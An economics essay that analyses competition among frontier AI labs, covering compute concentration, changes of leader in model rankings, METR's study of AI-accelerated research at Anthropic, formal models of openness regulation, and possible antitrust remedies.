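Moonshot, an open-weight developer, can come within months of Anthropic's best public model, yet such developers collect only a few percent of the industry's revenue. *Old Moats for New Models*, a 2024 paper by the economists Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, predicted something like this. It argued that secrecy and patents would not keep rivals out for long, but that a few firms would dominate anyway because they control the complementary assets an AI company needs. The economists expected most newcomers to build applications on the leaders' models, much as app developers build on smartphones.

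Azoulay and colleagues drew their evidence on secrecy from the Llama leak of March 2023. Within a month, outside developers had released versions that followed instructions better or ran on ordinary computers. By the end of that year, 30 percent of the language models introduced by start-ups and academic groups were built on Llama or its direct descendants. But customers kept adopting the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Azoulay and colleagues doubted that openness alone brings competition, and gave insulin as an example. Patents on the formulation of synthetic insulin expired more than two decades ago, but Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market.

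The least settled part of the argument is whether leading labs can keep their knowledge secret. Azoulay and colleagues found that labs have many ways to do so, such as withholding weights and details of training data, but expected this protection to weaken as AI engineers became less scarce and moved between companies. The short lag of open-weight models behind closed ones suggests that they were right, at least about models that the public can use.

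### Six assets

Azoulay and colleagues listed six complementary assets: computing power, the ability to serve models to customers, safety and governance systems, benchmarks, training data, and data network effects (improvements that come from having more users).

Computing power has proved a more important barrier than data or customers. Azoulay and colleagues illustrated the scale required with Meta's plan to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, worth about $10 billion at retail prices. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, about 17 times as many as two years earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

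About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and training, at a cost of around $8 billion by these figures. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. The price of a single run, such as the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3, is therefore a poor guide to the cost of competing with OpenAI.

The other half of OpenAI's computing, equivalent to about 870,000 H100s, served its users. That is more than Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) used for everything. A newcomer can rent this capacity but would find it harder to attract users. Azoulay and colleagues expected the owners of browsers and messaging apps to make their own models the default. OpenAI, which had neither when it launched ChatGPT, said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Alphabet, which owns Chrome and Android, said in October that Google's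 Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. Owning the default helps, but it did not stop OpenAI, which was first with a popular product.

Safety work becomes a barrier mainly when governments or customers demand it. Azoulay and colleagues compared this effect to that of Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, which increased concentration among companies that provide services to websites. So far many businesses have demanded little. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, use Chinese models whose developers publish little about safety. Two House committee chairs have proposed barring those models from federal contract work, which would make security a stronger barrier.

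Training data has become expensive for companies that face American copyright suits. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is more than most start-ups could pay. But Moonshot and DeepSeek have stayed close to the frontier without the leaders' private data, though they may have replaced some of it through distillation.

Azoulay and colleagues thought it was too early to tell whether data network effects would favor large companies. Evidence since then suggests that these effects are weaker in AI than in search. ChatGPT has a far larger consumer audience than Claude, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads the rankings. A click shows which search result a person preferred, but people often don't notice when a chatbot gives them a wrong answer. Coding tools could produce more useful data, because programmers accept or reject each suggestion.

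Benchmarks have given the leading labs the least protection from competitors. Epoch AI and government testers in Britain and the United States now run their own comparisons of models, so the labs don't control the tests. Outsiders still can't test the models that labs keep to themselves.

### The firm that would stay open

Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for an open alternative was a "rogue" technology giant, with Meta in mind, that released its models to hurt its rivals. Such a firm might gain free improvements from outside developers, attract researchers, and sell services that work with its models. They doubted that it would keep its models open, because Google had tightened its control of Android when that suited it. Their doubts proved justified in 2026, when Meta kept its new flagship models closed.

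Cloud companies have a steadier reason to release weights, because they earn money when customers run the models on their machines. Alibaba charges for hosting its Qwen models. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) cites a count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Qwen. Amazon, the largest cloud provider, released the best American open-weight model. But Alibaba keeps its largest models closed, so even a cloud company may hold back what it can sell at a higher price.

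A rogue giant might also discourage other entrants. Azoulay and colleagues warned that free models reduce the profit others can make from building models, which pushes newcomers toward applications. The share prices of Z.ai and MiniMax fell when Moonshot released Kimi K3, which fits this warning, though Moonshot is itself a newcomer.

### How concentrated computing power is

We can't calculate an HHI for the whole AI market because no public data reliably cover every developer's sales. We can use Epoch AI's estimates to calculate one for the computing power that five leading American labs used in December 2025.

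| Lab | Computing used (millions of H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

These shares give an HHI of about 2,200, the same as for 4.5 equal firms. The minimum for five firms is 2,000, so the result mainly shows that the five are fairly evenly matched. Shares within Epoch AI's ranges give an HHI of at most about 2,800. The calculation excludes Chinese labs and all smaller developers, and it measures an input, not sales.

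Ownership of the chips is a separate market. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. According to its *Who owns the world’s compute?*, Google alone holds about 25 percent of the computing power sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of that is in chips Google designed itself. If the other four companies held equal shares and everyone else's were tiny, the HHI would be about 1,150. Their shares are not equal, so the true figure is higher, but it could well be below the 1,800 threshold. Concentration is much higher earlier in the supply chain, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips.

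OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and Google competes with both. Chip designers without factories depend on TSMC in a similar way. Renting allowed both start-ups to become leading labs, but it also gives the hardware's owners a share of the profits.

A new lab would have to compete for chips with Nvidia's four or five largest customers, which Epoch AI reports have accounted for about half of Nvidia's data-center revenue since 2024. Mantell and Stewart project that the largest cloud and internet companies will spend $770 billion on data centers and other capital goods in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. For now, the top labs probably use less than half of the world's AI computing, which leaves capacity for others to rent. But Epoch AI expects the top labs may take a much larger share within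 a few years, which would make it harder for a newcomer to get enough.

Revenue figures are less reliable because the labs have counted sales through resellers differently. When Microsoft, Amazon and others resell the labs' models, Anthropic counts all the revenue, whereas OpenAI counted only 20 percent of it before 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

It is clearer that Anthropic's revenue has been growing faster than OpenAI's. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* put OpenAI's growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold. At those rates, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in about 16 months if it started with a quarter of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI has since slowed, and The Wall Street Journal reported that its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly unchanged from two months earlier.

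### Changes of leader

The best evidence that closed labs still compete is how often they overtake each other. The table lists the main changes of leader through 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

| Date | Model that took first place | Company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (updated) | OpenAI |
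| August 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 | xAI |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google |

First place in the ranking based on votes changed hands at least seven times in the 20 months from March 2024, and OpenAI and Google also traded it more briefly in late 2024. Votes can reward a pleasant style, and some of the leads were tiny, but rankings based on test scores have also changed leaders often. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's ranking, which uses test scores, in December 2026.

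These labs all kept the methods behind these models largely secret, but secrecy did not protect the leader. xAI is the clearest case of an outsider taking the lead. Musk founded it in 2023, and it reached first place in less than two years, after raising about $12 billion in 2024, but it did not stay there. By the end of 2025 it used the least computing of the five labs in Epoch AI's table, and SpaceX, which now owns it, rents some of its data centers to Anthropic and Google.

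The lead in AI has kept changing, but only among four companies, all with access to billions of dollars. This is close to what Sutton's model of a quality race predicts, though the model does not predict which of the few firms will lead.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Secrecy would matter more if a lab's own models did much of its research. Engineers who left Bell Labs or Fairchild took their know-how with them. Know-how built into an AI model would not leave with departing staff, so a lab that kept its best models in-house could keep more of what it learned. If those models also made the next ones easier to build, a small lead might grow.

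METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether this is happening. The work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

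METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

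The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the acceleration in AI development. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work.

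Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and describe in general terms what was missing. Rivals therefore learned roughly how much faster Anthropic was moving, but not how it had sped up.

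In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A lead can grow this way only if AI speeds up research by more than research gets harder. Suppose a new model takes six months to build and makes the lab's research 30 percent faster. If the next model needs 20 percent more work, it will take about five and a half months, and later ones will arrive sooner still. If it needs 40 percent more work, it will take almost six and a half months, and progress will slow.

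Even if progress speeds up, a rival six months behind on the same path stays six months behind, but its products look worse by comparison because each month brings more progress. The delay grows only if the leader has something the rival can't get, such as a secret method or more computing power.

A lead may not grow indefinitely, because the parts of research that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole can go. If coding takes half of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times faster, research as a whole goes only 1.8 times as fast, and no improvement in coding alone can more than double the overall speed. Thomas Kwa of METR makes a similar argument, though others at METR disagree. Experiments also need chips, and Google has about as many as OpenAI and probably more than Anthropic.

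Rivals can use AI for research too. If a leader had doubled its pace a year ago and a follower three months behind had not, the follower would now be seven and a half months behind. But in December the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best closed one on Raschka's measure. Either the followers have sped up as well, or the leaders' extra progress is in models they have not released. The second explanation is quite possible, because Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly have much stronger unreleased models.

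### What formal models say about openness rules

Two groups of economists and computer scientists have modeled what happens when governments push AI companies to be more open. Both study companies that build products by adapting someone else's model, such as the maker of the coding tool Cursor, rather than companies that train their own frontier models, so their results apply mostly to competition among applications.

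Xu and colleagues consider a developer that prices its model and decides how much to disclose about it. A second company, the deployer, adapts the model for its customers. Later a rival developer offers another model, and the deployer decides whether to switch. Disclosure makes the first model easier to adapt, but some of it also helps the deployer adapt the rival's model. Working with the first model gives the deployer experience that makes staying with it cheaper. The developer's best strategy depends on how much that experience is worth.

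| Value of experience with one model | Developer's strategy | Price | Disclosure | Deployer's later choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | "Harvest" | High | Full | Switches to the rival |
| Medium | "Defend" | High | Restricted | Stays |
| High | "Dominate" | Low | Partial, but more than under Defend | Stays |

If the law required full disclosure, a developer that would have chosen Dominate could no longer keep the deployer. It would have no reason to charge a low price at the start, so it would raise the price and earn what it could before the deployer left. The deployer might then invest less in its product even though the model was more open. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap when the early loss is larger than the later gain from easier switching. In other cases, the rule leaves society at least as well off.

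The trap can disappear if the deployer's experience carries over to other models. Experience seems fairly portable for at least some products, since Cursor already combines models from several developers and customers on OpenRouter switch often. The trap is therefore less likely than if each model needed its own specialists.

Subsidies can also backfire. If a government pays a deployer 10 toward each unit of model use, the developer might raise its price by 15 and disclose less, so the deployer pays 5 more. Under other conditions, a small subsidy benefits consumers, the deployer and both developers. The analysis assumes that the quality of the developers' models is fixed, so it leaves out the race to improve them that dominates the real market.

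Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, study exemptions like those in the EU's AI Act, which spares open-source models some documentation duties. In their model, a developer chooses how open to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. A regulator sets a threshold θ, and any model less open than θ bears a cost p. The developer opens its model up to the threshold only if

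p ≥ θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁.

α₀ is the model's performance at release, and α₁ is its performance after another company has adapted it. Revenue equals α₁. δ is the developer's share of revenue from a closed model, ε is its gain in reputation from opening the model, and c is the cost of running the model.

Suppose α₀ and α₁ are both 1, δ is 0.5, ε is 0.1 and c is 0.01. To make the developer open its model halfway (θ = 0.5), the cost p must be at least 0.695, or about 70 percent of revenue. A documentation duty is unlikely to cost a leading lab that much, so in Qiu and colleagues' model exemptions would not persuade it to open up. But this result depends heavily on their assumption that releasing a better model costs proportionally more. In this example, opening the model halfway costs half of its revenue. Without that cost, the required p falls to about 20 percent of revenue, which is still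 high.

In Qiu and colleagues' economic model, a moderate openness rule can benefit both the developer and the company that adapts its AI model when that AI model earns little on its own. When the AI model is strong, openness mostly shifts money from the developer to the adapter. If the rule's threshold and cost are both too high, the developer either keeps the AI model closed and pays, or withdraws it from the market. The analysis leaves out competing developers and safety risks, the two things that matter most for leading labs.

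### Remedies and their risks

Shared computing power is the easiest remedy to defend on safety grounds, because whoever owns the chips can see who uses them and stop suspicious work. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that research funding agencies negotiate large deals with AI companies and hand out credits to universities and start-ups. They cite the late 1990s, when the National Institutes of Health helped negotiate simple terms for academic use of DuPont's genetically modified mice. A $1 billion public program could pay for a lot of academic research and safety testing, but not for a new frontier lab, since OpenAI's 2026 budget is almost $1 billion a week.

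The history of chip design suggests that fair access to private computing capacity could do more for competition in AI than a small public cloud. TSMC did not compete with the newcomers whose chips it made. Google and Amazon, however, rent chips to AI labs while building models of their own, so fair access might require rules against favoring their own labs.

Forcing AI labs to share user data would probably help competition less than it does in search, where Google's rivals lacked data on rare queries. User data has not yet determined who builds the best AI model, and chatbot conversations are often more private than searches.

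Compulsory licensing worked when patents were the main obstacle, as they were for Bell's inventions outside the telephone business. AI patents have blocked few people, so a license would need to cover a model's weights or access to the model. Sharing weights is risky because they can't be recalled once they are public, and the best models can find and exploit software flaws. Access is safer because the lab can still refuse dangerous requests, though a rival could train its own model on the outputs, which is called distillation. Azoulay and colleagues thought compulsory licensing might be justified later but preferred lighter measures while the industry was young, partly because forced sharing could weaken the incentive to improve.

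California and the EU already require leading developers to publish some safety information, which helps the public but doesn't show competitors how to build a model. Requiring labs to publish their training methods would help rivals more, but those rivals might include developers with weak safeguards. It might also lead the labs to do less research, as companies did when rivals used what they published. A delay would reduce both problems. But if labs published after 18 months, as patent offices do, most of the information would come too late to help followers who were less than a year behind. The rule would help mainly with methods the labs had used only in models they never released.

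In METR's work at Anthropic, outsiders see secret evidence and publish their conclusions. This addresses the danger that a lab is hiding risks, but it doesn't help anyone compete with the lab.

A pause in AI development could help or hurt competition, depending on whom and what it covers. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' fear that a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as many others are trying to catch up. That would be likely if the rules were expensive to follow, as drug trials became after 1962, or if everyone had to stop development while the leaders kept selling the best models. If only the leaders had to stop, followers a few months behind could catch up. But a pause that covered releases and allowed internal research would let the leaders pull further ahead without anyone outside being able to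 measure the gap.
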